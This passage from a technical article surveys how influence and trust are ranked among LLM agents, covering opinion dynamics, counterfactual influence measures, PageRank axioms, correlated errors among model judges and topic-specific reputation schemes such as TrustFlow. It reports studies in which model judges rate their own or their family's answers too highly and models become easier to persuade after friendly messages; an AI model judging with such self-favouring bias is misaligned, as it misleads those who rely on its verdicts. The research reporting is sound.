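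The simulations with stubborn agents fit DeGroot's model less well. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10 per cent of the population at a probability of 0.95 for the true answer. If the other agents simply averaged their own opinion with a random neighbour's, a population starting at 0.5 would reach about 0.86 within the 30 rounds. In the simulations, which used each model's measured responses, the stubborn agents moved the final average by at most 0.15. They mostly prevented agreement. Agents that would dominate under simple averaging may have only modest influence when the others have strong tendencies of their own.

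Differences between agents matter more in a mixed group. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five different models discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds and estimated how much weight each gave the others. Solving t = tT for their DeGroot estimates gives these influence weights:

| Model | Influence weight |
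|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.07 |

The ranking is fragile. In a second discussion, the agents' first messages stayed in their prompts, and He and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model instead. Mistral Large was the only agent with an appreciable attachment to its first opinion. When the fitted model is run to its limit, that opinion accounts for more than 99 per cent of every agent's final opinion. Each fit uses only one set of starting opinions, and He and colleagues warn that another set might give a different pattern.

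None of these experiments shows whether the central agents were more accurate than the others. Questions about Noah's character and the merits of veganism have no right answer, and no agent in Dhayalkar's groups knew more than the rest.

### Structural and causal influence

An influence weight calculated from a graph measures structural influence and serves as a prediction of causal influence. An agent's causal influence is how the result changes when somebody removes the agent, blocks its message or replaces what it wrote. Structural and causal influence can differ widely, because a graph shows that a message arrived but not whether it changed anything.

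In *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows*, Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) presented CAIR, a method that replaces one agent's output with a very different but still plausible one, reruns the rest of the workflow, and measures how much the final text changes. They compared rankings from CAIR and from eigenvector centrality with a reference ranking in 30 small workflows. The table shows how often each method picked the same most influential agent as the reference.

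| Type of workflow | Eigenvector centrality | CAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: each agent passes its work to the next | 48% | 35% |
| Orchestrator: one agent directs all the others | 100% | 100% |
| Router: one agent chooses which chain will run | 0% | 93% |

The graph is enough to find an orchestrator, but it was never enough to find the two most influential agents in workflows with an orchestrator, probably because all the agents under the orchestrator have the same position. Centrality failed completely in workflows with a router, possibly because a router has many connections but takes no further part once it has chosen a chain.

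The reference ranking was itself estimated by a statistical model trained on 150 recorded runs for each function of a workflow. CAIR's formula also gives higher scores to agents that act later, even when their effect is the same. It multiplies the change in an agent's output by the fraction of the workflow still to run, counting that agent, and subtracts the result from the change in the final text. Suppose that in a chain of four agents, replacing an agent's output changes it by 0.8 and the final text by 0.7. The last agent scores 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, while the first scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The reference ranking also put late agents high, so the formula alone doesn't explain the pattern.

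Rewriting a transcript to remove a message can change the result even if the message was irrelevant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) controlled for this with a sham edit, which rewrote the context but kept the messages that supported a chosen statement. The statement had a probability of 0.958 in ordinary replays and 0.960 after the sham edit. Removing the supporting messages cut this to 0.021, which is strong evidence that they caused the statement.

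### Different interventions give different rankings

An agent with a large effect on the final text can make the result better or worse, so an operator also needs to know which. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) blocks one link at a time and measures the change in task score. If the score rises when a link is blocked, this suggests that the group would do better without that link.

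Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, showed that an agent's measured importance depends on whether it is removed or given a different underlying model. They studied teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four sets of tasks, including planning in the game Minecraft. In teams with an orchestrator, when they removed agents one by one or in combination, importance was concentrated in a few agents, particularly the orchestrator, because the team could hardly function without it. When they replaced the agents' models instead, importance was spread much more evenly, so the team relied much more on having an orchestrator than on which model filled that role. On a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally, removal scored 0.58 and replacement 0.93.

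Measuring influence by removing one agent at a time can undervalue agents that duplicate each other's work. If a team has two equally good translators and needs only one, removing either changes nothing, so both appear worthless. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the teams it could join, and would give each translator half the credit. Lu and colleagues found this problem in office tasks where two agents had the same role. For most other teams, removing one agent at a time gave a ranking similar to the Shapley value's, with between a twelfth and a half of the computation.

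An agent's influence ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. In a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind the "specialist" slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's ethics score more than any other replacement did. An operator who ranked the agents only by diagnostic accuracy would have kept the specialist's original model, even though it harmed the ethics score most.

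### Asking the agents instead

Interventions require many reruns, which could be avoided if a model reliably predicted their results. Lu and colleagues had language models predict the result of removing agents from the Minecraft teams. The predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the models predicted success where the reduced team failed.

DyLAN (Dynamic LLM-Agent Network), an older method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has agents rate one another during a discussion in several rounds and calculates an "agent importance score" for each. Each agent rates the answers it received from the previous round. Starting from the final round, the method passes importance back in proportion to those ratings, then adds up what each agent received over all the rounds. The least important agents can then be dropped from the team. Lu and colleagues describe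 the method as propagating peer ratings through the communication graph, which makes it closely similar to power iteration with a fixed number of steps. If the three-agent network's trust shares were the ratings in a three-round discussion, A and C would each score 1.17 and B would score 0.67.

Such a score depends on accurate ratings, and a model's stated opinion of a peer may not match how it responds to that peer. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire about their trust in another agent. They also measured how much the models would invest with that agent and how easily it could persuade them. The questionnaire answers had either little correlation with this behaviour or a strongly negative one. A few friendly messages beforehand made the models easier to persuade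 with the same arguments. DyLAN's ratings may be more reliable because its agents rate specific answers rather than a relationship, but these results are a reason to check ratings against behaviour.

### Recognising a reliable peer

Reliable agents would have more influence if their peers could tell which agents were reliable. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They showed it five past questions with the answers of four peers. One peer was always right and the other three were always wrong, but the record didn't show which answers were correct. The model had to name the most reliable peer before it saw a new question and the peers' answers to it.

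On the GPQA science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the right peer in 85 to 92.5 per cent of 40 test cases. Qwen3 4B and 8B did so in 40 to 52.5 per cent, even though the researchers had trained them for the task. Guessing would be right in 25 per cent of cases.

The stronger models had an advantage because they could answer most of the past questions themselves. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 82.5 per cent on GPQA without help. The models that are best at finding a reliable peer therefore tend to need one least, but they can still benefit. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90 per cent alone and 97.5 per cent when it first identified a peer and then saw the peers' final answers.

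Real peers would be harder to tell apart than one that is always right and three that are always wrong. For example, one peer might be right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. A reader who knew the answers to all five questions and chose the peer with the higher score, tossing a coin after a tie, would pick the more accurate peer only 64 per cent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also reversed the peers' behaviour after the history, so that the peer with the perfect record answered the new question incorrectly. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on GPQA fell from 85 to 75 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash relied much more heavily on the record, and its accuracy fell from 97.5 to 35 per cent, far below its accuracy with no peers.

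## When honest agents still produce a wrong ranking

A recursive ranking can be wrong even if every agent reports honestly and nobody tries to manipulate it. The calculation depends on assumptions about how trust works, and ordinary agents violate most of them.

### The PageRank axioms

*Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2005) makes some of these assumptions explicit. It lists five axioms and proves that PageRank is the only ranking rule that meets all five. The proof covers the undamped version, t = tT, on networks where every agent can reach every other and each agent splits its trust equally among those it endorses.

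| Axiom | Condition | What a designer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | Renaming the agents doesn't change the order | Only the arrows count, and not what anyone knows about an agent from elsewhere |
| Self edge | An agent that adds an arrow to itself moves ahead of any agent it was level with, and the others keep their order | Self-endorsement is worth something |
| Vote by committee | An agent can endorse others through intermediaries that copy its choices without changing the order | Trust loses nothing on the way through an intermediary |
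| Collapsing | Merging two agents that endorse the same agents, but share no endorsers, doesn't change the order of the rest | Two separate opinions that agree count for no more than one opinion with the same total standing |
| Proxy | If several equally ranked agents endorse only one agent, which endorses the same number of others, linking the two sides directly doesn't change the order of the rest | Trust from one endorser is interchangeable with trust from another |

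The self-edge axiom would break the tie between A and C in the three-agent network if A also endorsed itself. With A's trust split three ways, the scores become 0.5 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.33 for C. In general, an agent that keeps a share s of its trust for itself multiplies its score by 1/(1 − s), before rescaling. A platform can delete self-endorsements, but Altman and Tennenholtz point out that a companion agent can have the same effect. If A hires a proofreader that works only with A, the two may endorse each other in good faith, and A then leads C by 0.43 to 0.29.

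Collapsing is harder to defend. If two agents with different endorsers both find C reliable, most people would consider that better evidence than one agent's opinion. PageRank adds up the endorsers' standing and ignores whether they reached their opinions independently.

The versions used in practice violate some of the axioms. Damping violates vote by committee, because trust loses 15 per cent at each extra step, and seeds violate isomorphism, because the ranking depends on which agents are chosen as seeds. Some compromise is unavoidable anyway. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008) proves that no general rule can satisfy two other reasonable conditions together. Roughly, the first is that an agent with more and better-ranked endorsers should rank higher, and the second is that the order of two agents should depend only on how their endorsers rank against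 one another.

### Does trust pass along a chain?

All the recursive methods assume that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A has some reason to trust C. Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that this doesn't hold in general. If it did, B could add agents to the list of those A trusts, without A's consent or even its knowledge.

In an example from *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013), Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because it has always given him excellent service. Alice trusts his advice but gets a worse deal, because Carol treats Bob well in the hope of going out with him. Bob was honest and his own trust in Carol was justified, but his experience was a poor guide to how she would treat anyone else. Similarly, a translation agent might use a better model for its largest client than for a newcomer.

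Christianson also examines a flawed proof that trust is transitive. Carol tells Alice something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe it if he knew what Carol had said, because he trusts Carol, and that she should therefore believe it too, because she trusts Bob's competence. One sign of the flaw is that the argument never uses the assumption that Bob is honest. It fails because Carol might say something different to Bob, or mean something different by the same words. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a backup of Bob's cryptographic key and asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain number. Alice believes the number is his key, but Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed the key.

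Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, accepts that trust can pass along a chain, but only under certain conditions. He distinguishes trusting someone to do a job (functional trust) from trusting them to recommend others for it (referral trust). In a valid chain, the last link must be functional trust and every earlier link must be referral trust. All the links must also concern the same kind of job. If Bob is a babysitter Alice relies on, and Eric is the mechanic Bob relies on, Alice still has no reason to trust Eric with either job.

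Most interaction graphs record only functional trust, since a hire shows that one agent wanted another's work. PageRank and EigenTrust then use the same arrows as referral trust. With α = 0.85, 15 per cent of the total score comes from the restart distribution and another 13 per cent has passed along one arrow. The remaining 72 per cent has passed along at least two, so it depends on some agent's ability to choose others. An honest agent may lack that ability. In the forum discussion *Scaling Networks of Trust*, one contributor describes people who seem too naive to lie but also too naive to spot a liar.

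The best response is to score the recommendations themselves. A platform could record which agent recommended a translator, who followed the advice and how the job went. It could then compute recommender scores r from these records alone and use them to weight the functional trust table F, so that rF gives each performer's score. Alice's bad experience at the garage would lower Bob's score as a recommender, even though he was honest. If A and B in the three-agent network proved equally good recommenders and C a useless one, C would score 0.75 as a performer and B 0.25. A would score zero because only C endorses it.

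The drawback is that platforms rarely have the data this requires, because they record hires more often than advice. Systems in which models judge other models have plenty of such data, since a verdict is a kind of recommendation. *EigenBench* still weights each judge by how well others rate its answers, on the premise that better-behaved models judge better.

### Three copies of one model

If agents built on the same model make the same errors, a recursive score can magnify them.

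Suppose a network has five honest agents. Three are copies of one model, and D and E run two different models. The copies find one another's answers convincing, so they keep 90 per cent of their trust among themselves. D and E give the copies 40 per cent of theirs. If x is the copies' combined score, the trust leaving their group must equal the trust entering it:

0.1x = 0.4(1 − x)

The solution is x = 0.8, so the copies hold 80 per cent of all trust although they make up 60 per cent of the population. A plain average of the five agents' trust would give the copies 70 per cent, and damping with an even restart would give them 75 per cent.

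If the group then weights its opinions by these scores, it loses most of the benefit of having five members. Assume that each model's error has a variance of 1, that the copies always make the same error, and that D and E score 0.1 each. The variance of the group's error is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, equivalent to about 1.5 independent agents. Giving each of the three models an equal vote would reduce the variance to 0.33.

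Merging the copies into one agent alone doesn't help. Their trust in one another becomes the merged agent's trust in itself, and the equation still gives it a score of 0.8. If the platform also ignores self-trust, the merged agent must give all its trust to D and E, and its score falls to 0.29. But this fix requires the platform to know which agents share a model, and it discards differences between them. Those differences can be large, since prompted personas accounted for most of the variation in one of the kindness tests.

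### How alike are different models' errors?

Merging copies is not enough, because different models' errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models got the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

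A simple formula turns such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As more judges join, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. The answer counted as correct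 was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Kohli tried two standard methods of reweighting the judges, one of which weights them by their accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. An eigenvector ranking also reweights the same votes, so it is unlikely to do much better.

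Better models share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across many models, including some with no known connection. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among judges choosing the better of two responses. The table gives their results on 400 pairs.

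| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Recursive scoring moves weight towards the best models, and so towards judges that tend to be wrong together. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. Adding the small models brought in more independent evidence, but the three strongest models still had the most accurate vote, so independence helps only if the extra judges are also reasonably good.

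Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' shared errors before choosing how to combine their votes. They designed a filter that gives less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors, and a procedure that used 100 human-labelled examples to choose between this filter and simpler rules. The procedure chose plain majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets. The main drawback is the need for labelled examples, since people use peer ranking largely because they have no answer key.

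### Models that favour their own answers

A model may also rate its own answers too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. It compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other judges gave that answer, so that ranking a good answer highly would not count as bias. Every model favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. Hiding names, as *EigenBench* does, therefore gives little protection against this bias.

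The preference extends to models from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families of open models gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points when the researchers compared different judges of the same answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others was misleading, because it put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, since allowing for how predictable each judge found the text reduced it by 61 per cent. These were older models, and their verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 55 per cent of cases.

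Not every study finds the bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge Qwen 72B was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than other judges were. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text in data on how models choose between texts. Its title suggests that the models share a taste, which is a different problem because it would not show up as disagreement between them.

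The effect on a ranking depends on how much the bias differs between models. By the 1/(1 − s) rule, if every model keeps the same extra share of trust for itself, the undamped scores don't change. If one model keeps an extra 3.4 per cent and an otherwise equal one keeps 8.4 per cent, the second scores about 5 per cent higher, or 9 points on the *EigenBench* scale. That could reorder nearly tied models. Leaving out self-judgements removes a model's direct vote for itself, but it discards some data and leaves the model's preference for others in its family. A panel with equal numbers of models from each family would reduce the effect of that preference. Awuni and colleagues found that departing from such a balance changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise results.

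### How much evidence is behind a share of trust?

Scaling discards the number of jobs behind each share, so B in the three-agent network passes its entire score of 0.2 to C even if B has hired C only once.

Jøsang keeps the amount of evidence visible by replacing a single number with an opinion. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1. In the usual conversion, an agent with g good and h bad jobs gets

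b = g/(g + h + 2), d = h/(g + h + 2), u = 2/(g + h + 2)

An agent's expected success rate is the belief b plus a share of the uncertainty u, usually half. A newcomer and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad jobs both have an expected rate of 0.5, but the newcomer's uncertainty is 1 and the other agent's is about 0.02. A buyer might reasonably try the newcomer and avoid the other agent.

Uncertainty then grows along a chain. If Alice's belief in Bob as an adviser is 0.8 and Bob's belief in Carol is 0.9, Alice's belief in Carol is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If neither Alice nor Bob has any disbelief, the remaining 0.28 is uncertainty.

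Loops become a problem if a designer stops scaling the trust each agent gives out. Jøsang warns that advice should normally rest on first-hand experience, because otherwise the same evidence could travel round a loop and be counted again as new. He notes that PageRank can relax this rule because it scales trust. Without scaling, the designer must therefore cut the loops, which in the three-agent network means deleting arrows based on real experience.

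A less drastic repair keeps the recursion but lets each agent pass on only as much trust as its experience supports, and spreads the rest evenly over all agents, including itself. If B passes on only a tenth of its trust through its one job, the scores become 0.4 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.31 for C. C no longer ties with A, as hoped, but B's score has risen from 0.2, partly because some of the trust it couldn't place came back to it. To prevent this, a designer would have to send that trust elsewhere, which would favour whichever agents received it.

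### Distrust

Recursive scores have no natural way to represent distrust. EigenTrust discards it. Hubbell's method allows negative weights, but with them the enemy of an enemy would count as a friend. Jøsang says it might be reasonable for Alice to trust someone Bob distrusts if she thinks Bob is trying to trick her, but that such reasoning can quickly involve several levels of deception.

Among honest agents, it is usually wrong for A to trust C because A distrusts B and B distrusts C. Suppose B correctly identifies a translator as good or bad with probability p. A bad review from B then multiplies the odds that C is bad by p/(1 − p). This factor is 2.3 when p is 0.7, and 1 when p is 0.5, so a review from an agent that is guessing doesn't change the odds. B's bad review counts in C's favour only when p is below 0.5, meaning B is wrong more often than right. But A may distrust B only because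 B translates badly, and a bad translator can still be a fair judge of others.

The usual repair computes the scores from positive trust alone and then applies distrust for one step:

final score of j = t(j) − the sum of t(i)D(i,j) over all agents i

where D(i,j) is how much i distrusts j. If C distrusts B by 0.3 in the three-agent network, B's score falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08. No enemy's enemy gains anything. But the agents that B endorsed keep the trust they got from it, even if C's complaint is that B has terrible judgement.

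Opinions work better in this case because Alice's distrust of an adviser becomes uncertainty about whatever the adviser says. If she distrusts Bob completely, his advice doesn't change her opinion. This version still has the same problem with loops.

A ranking that ignores distrust can harm honest agents. *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a network contains several colluding groups, EigenTrust confuses malicious agents with honest but ineffective ones, because both have low scores. A slow but honest translator could then be listed as a suspected fraud.

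### Popularity feedback

A published ranking changes the data used to compute the next one. Clients hire the top-ranked agents, those agents collect more successes, and the new records keep them at the top.

This can create a large gap between equally good agents. Suppose two equally good translators have each done one job, and each new client chooses between them with probabilities equal to their shares of past jobs. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run every split of the work is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one translator ends up with more than three quarters of it. A ranking based on the number of jobs would show a clear winner, and the result would look stable because the shares eventually settle.

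Using success rates instead of counts removes this bias, but clients may still never retry a good agent that fails early. Suppose one translator succeeds at 90 per cent of jobs and another at 80 per cent. Each gets one trial, and then every client hires whichever has the higher success rate so far. There is an 8 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.8) that the better translator fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. The better translator then never gets another job, because its success rate stays at zero while the other's stays above zero.

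Recursive rankings have a further problem because reputable clients use them too. When such a client hires the top translator only because it is ranked first, the hire reflects no new judgement, but it still counts as an endorsement from a respected agent. A platform could exclude hires that followed its own ranking, but if most clients used the ranking, this would remove most of the data.

The standard fix is exploration, which means sending some jobs to lower-ranked agents. A marketplace that handles 10,000 translation jobs and assigns 5 per cent of them at random among forty translators gives each about 12 extra jobs. If the best translator succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the average one 70 per cent, this causes about 100 additional failures. Twelve jobs are enough to expose a very bad translator but not to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one. A more efficient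 method adds a bonus to the score of any agent with few jobs and reduces the bonus as its record grows. Some clients' contracts will still go to newcomers, and the platform may need to offer those clients a discount.

### Outdated scores

An agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight while the agent keeps its name, history and score. The operator may be making an honest attempt to save money or improve the service. The model may also change without the operator's knowledge if its provider updates it under the same name.

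Gradually discounting old records helps, but slowly. Under the 90-day half-life in Hori's proposal, if an agent works at a steady rate, records from its old model still carry 79 per cent of the weight 30 days after the model changes, and that share takes about 300 days to fall to 10 per cent. If the success rate drops from 95 to 60 per cent on the day of the change, the weighted average is still 88 per cent 30 days later. The agent's past endorsements of others also keep their influence, even though the model that made them has been replaced.

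A half-life of 7 days would cut the old model's share to 5 per cent after a month, but it would also make the scores much noisier. For an agent that does one job a day and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the typical random error in its estimated success rate would rise from about 2 percentage points to about 7. An agent with only a few jobs a month would have almost no usable record.

The alternative is to attach the score to each version of an agent and start again when its model changes. The old model's record then no longer counts for the new one, but this also penalises operators for improving their agents and gives them a reason to delay or hide changes. A platform could soften the penalty by carrying over part of the old score and repeating a fixed set of test jobs after each change. The tests cost money, and the platform would have to run them regularly to catch unannounced changes.

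## One score for everything or a score for each task

Even an up-to-date score can mislead if it covers every kind of work. A single score is enough when the same agent is best at every task. Otherwise, a user who needs a contract checked may hire the agent with the best average over contracts, translations and travel bookings, even if another agent is better at checking contracts.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured this effect on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the results. Each of their 14 agents paired one of four language models with one of four scaffolds, the software that organises a model's steps. All the agents attempted the same 168 tasks, which Xia and Wang sorted into seven skills by main app. GPT-4 Turbo with one scaffold was best at phone tasks, while GPT-4o was best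 at Venmo payments with a second scaffold and at Spotify with a third.

| How the agent is chosen | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best overall record | 48.8% |
| Best record in the task's main app | 54.2% |
| Best on the individual task, in hindsight | 79.8% |

Choosing by app completes about nine more tasks out of 168. On a graded score from 0 to 1, the gain is 0.041.

Some of that gain may be luck, because the agents were chosen and scored on the same tasks. On those tasks, choosing the top scorer in each app can't do worse than choosing one agent for all apps. If three equally good agents each had an independent 50 per cent chance of completing any task, and each app had 24 tasks, choosing the top scorer in each app would still appear to beat choosing the top scorer overall by about 5 percentage points.

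Xia and Wang repeated the comparison on each difficulty level of the standard tasks and on a separate, harder set.

| Tasks | Tasks per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain in graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty level 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty level 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty level 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

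They attribute the larger gains to the lower correlation between skills. But luck would produce much the same pattern, because it has more effect on who wins over 10 tasks than over 48, and noise also lowers the measured correlation. Choosing the agents on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

The agents are also old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page lists a pass rate of 73 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 18 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. If one model is that far ahead, it will probably win in most apps, and a single score will be enough. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was still 0.68 when the two came from different categories. Its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* says that one dimension of general capability dominates benchmark results.

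A single score can mislead when agents specialise. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has fixed bugs in 500 programs with a 92 per cent success rate, but whose only security record is ten jobs checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has an 88 per cent success rate over 50 debugging jobs and 85 per cent over 30 security audits, which were checked by human experts. A single success rate would favour the first agent for an audit of software that holds $10 million. The paper proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of task, so that an agent's record in one type doesn't count towards another. It reports no experiments.

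Keeping a separate score for each type of task leaves less evidence behind each score. An agent with 300 jobs spread evenly over 30 types of task has only ten jobs per score. If an agent's record is thin, a designer can supplement it with other agents' trust in it on the same topic, which keeps the recursion, or with the agent's own results on related tasks, which doesn't need it.

### A different restart for each topic

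Changing only the restart distribution of a recursive ranking can make it favour a topic. In *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, Haveliwala (2002) computed 16 rankings of the same web pages, one for each main topic of the Open Directory, a volunteer-compiled catalogue of websites. In the sports ranking, all the restart trust went to pages listed under sports and then flowed along the links as usual. When someone searches, a classifier estimates how strongly the query belongs to each topic, and these estimates weight the topic rankings. For "bicycling", the classifier gave 52 per cent to sports, 13 per cent to regional pages and 7 per cent to health.

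The rankings can be computed in advance because averaging their scores gives the same result as one calculation with the averaged restart distribution. In the three-agent network, A came first when it was the only seed, but C came first when B was the only seed. If A is the seed for contracts and B for translation, A leads C by 0.39 to 0.37 on a job that is half of each, with α = 0.85.

Five volunteers compared topic-sensitive PageRank with ordinary PageRank on ten searches. According to the journal version of Haveliwala's *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, 51 per cent of the topic-sensitive method's top ten results were relevant, against 28 per cent for ordinary PageRank, and most volunteers preferred the topic-sensitive results on eight of the ten searches.

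All the topics still share the same arrows, which is a serious limitation for agents. Suppose A hired B only to translate, and every other job in the three-agent network was a contract check. B is then the only agent anyone has hired as a translator, but with α = 0.85 it ranks last however the restart trust is distributed. Even when B is the only seed, it scores 0.29, behind both A and C.

Giving each topic its own arrows solves this. With an even restart, and if agents that hired no translators are treated as trusting everyone equally, B leads the translation ranking with 0.48, while A and C have 0.26 each. In the contracts ranking, B scores 0.05.

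*Topical Link Analysis for Web Search* (Nie, Davison and Qi, 2006) offers a compromise for web pages, keeping one set of links but giving each page a score for each topic. Its imaginary surfer usually stays interested in the same topic when following a link, and otherwise picks a topic from the content of the page. A page's topic scores add up to its ordinary PageRank. On 50 searches of US government pages, 14.8 per cent of the top ten results were relevant with this method, compared with 13.6 per cent for topic-sensitive PageRank and 13.4 per cent for ordinary PageRank, but the differences were not statistically significant.

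### TrustFlow

*TrustFlow*, a March 2026 proposal by Volodymyr Seliuchenko of the company Robutler, makes the arrows themselves depend on the topic. One version has separate arrows for each of a fixed list of topics, as in the translation example. The main version instead uses a language model to turn the text of each interaction into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that can be read as a direction. Texts on similar subjects have embeddings that point in similar directions. An agent's reputation is a vector in the same space. Its direction shows what the agent is known for, and its length shows how much reputation the agent has.

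The reputation of agent j is

R(j) = α × the sum of w(i,j) f(R(i), e(i,j)) over all agents i + (1 − α)V(j) + X(j)

Here w(i,j) is the share of its trust that i gives to j, and e(i,j) is the direction of their interaction, with length 1. V(j) is restart trust derived from what j has published, and X(j) adds outside evidence such as web authority. The function f decides how much of i's reputation passes along the arrow. In one version, called projection, it is

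f(R, e) = max(0, R · e) e

Suppose there are only two directions, medicine and law, and the sender's reputation is (0.8, 0.6). If the sender hires another agent for a purely medical job, e is (1, 0), and the arrow carries (0.8, 0) before weighting, so none of the sender's reputation in law passes to the other agent.

Another version, the scalar gate, multiplies the sender's whole reputation by the cosine of the angle between the job and that reputation, and passes on the result. The cosine measures how well the two match. In the example it is 0.8, so the arrow carries (0.64, 0.48), which gives the other agent a reputation in law even though the job was medical.

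To find an agent, the system turns the user's request into an embedding q and ranks the agents by R(j) · q. An agent can therefore rank highly by matching the request closely or by having a large reputation in roughly the right direction.

*TrustFlow* can also subtract trust when agents report misconduct. In the version with fixed topics, the reports pass through their own matrix with weight β, and convergence is guaranteed if

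α(1 + β) < 1

With α = 0.85, β must be below about 0.176, so a report can have only a small fraction of an endorsement's weight. Equal weights would require α below 0.5, and distant endorsements would then count for very little. In a test with β = 0.15, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60 to 66 per cent and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged.

### A gap in the convergence proof

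*TrustFlow* presents a proof that the main iteration converges to a single answer for any α below 1. The proof requires every version of f to be Lipschitz-1, meaning that its outputs for two reputations are never further apart than the reputations are. Multiplying by α then brings any two sets of reputations closer together at each step.

The scalar gate doesn't have this property. For example, suppose the sender's reputation could be either (1, 1) or (2, 1), which are a distance of 1 apart. For a job in the direction (1, 0), the gate multiplies the first by 0.71 and the second by 0.89, giving (0.71, 0.71) and (1.79, 0.89), which are 1.10 apart. The error in the proof is treating the gate as a fixed number between 0 and 1, when it changes with the reputation.

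The worst case can be calculated. If c is the cosine of the angle between the reputation and the job, the gate can stretch a small change in the reputation by a factor whose square is

(1 + c² + √(1 + 2c² − 3c⁴))/2

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when c² = 2/3, an angle of about 35 degrees. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2/√3, or about 1.155, so the guarantee holds only if α is below about 0.866.

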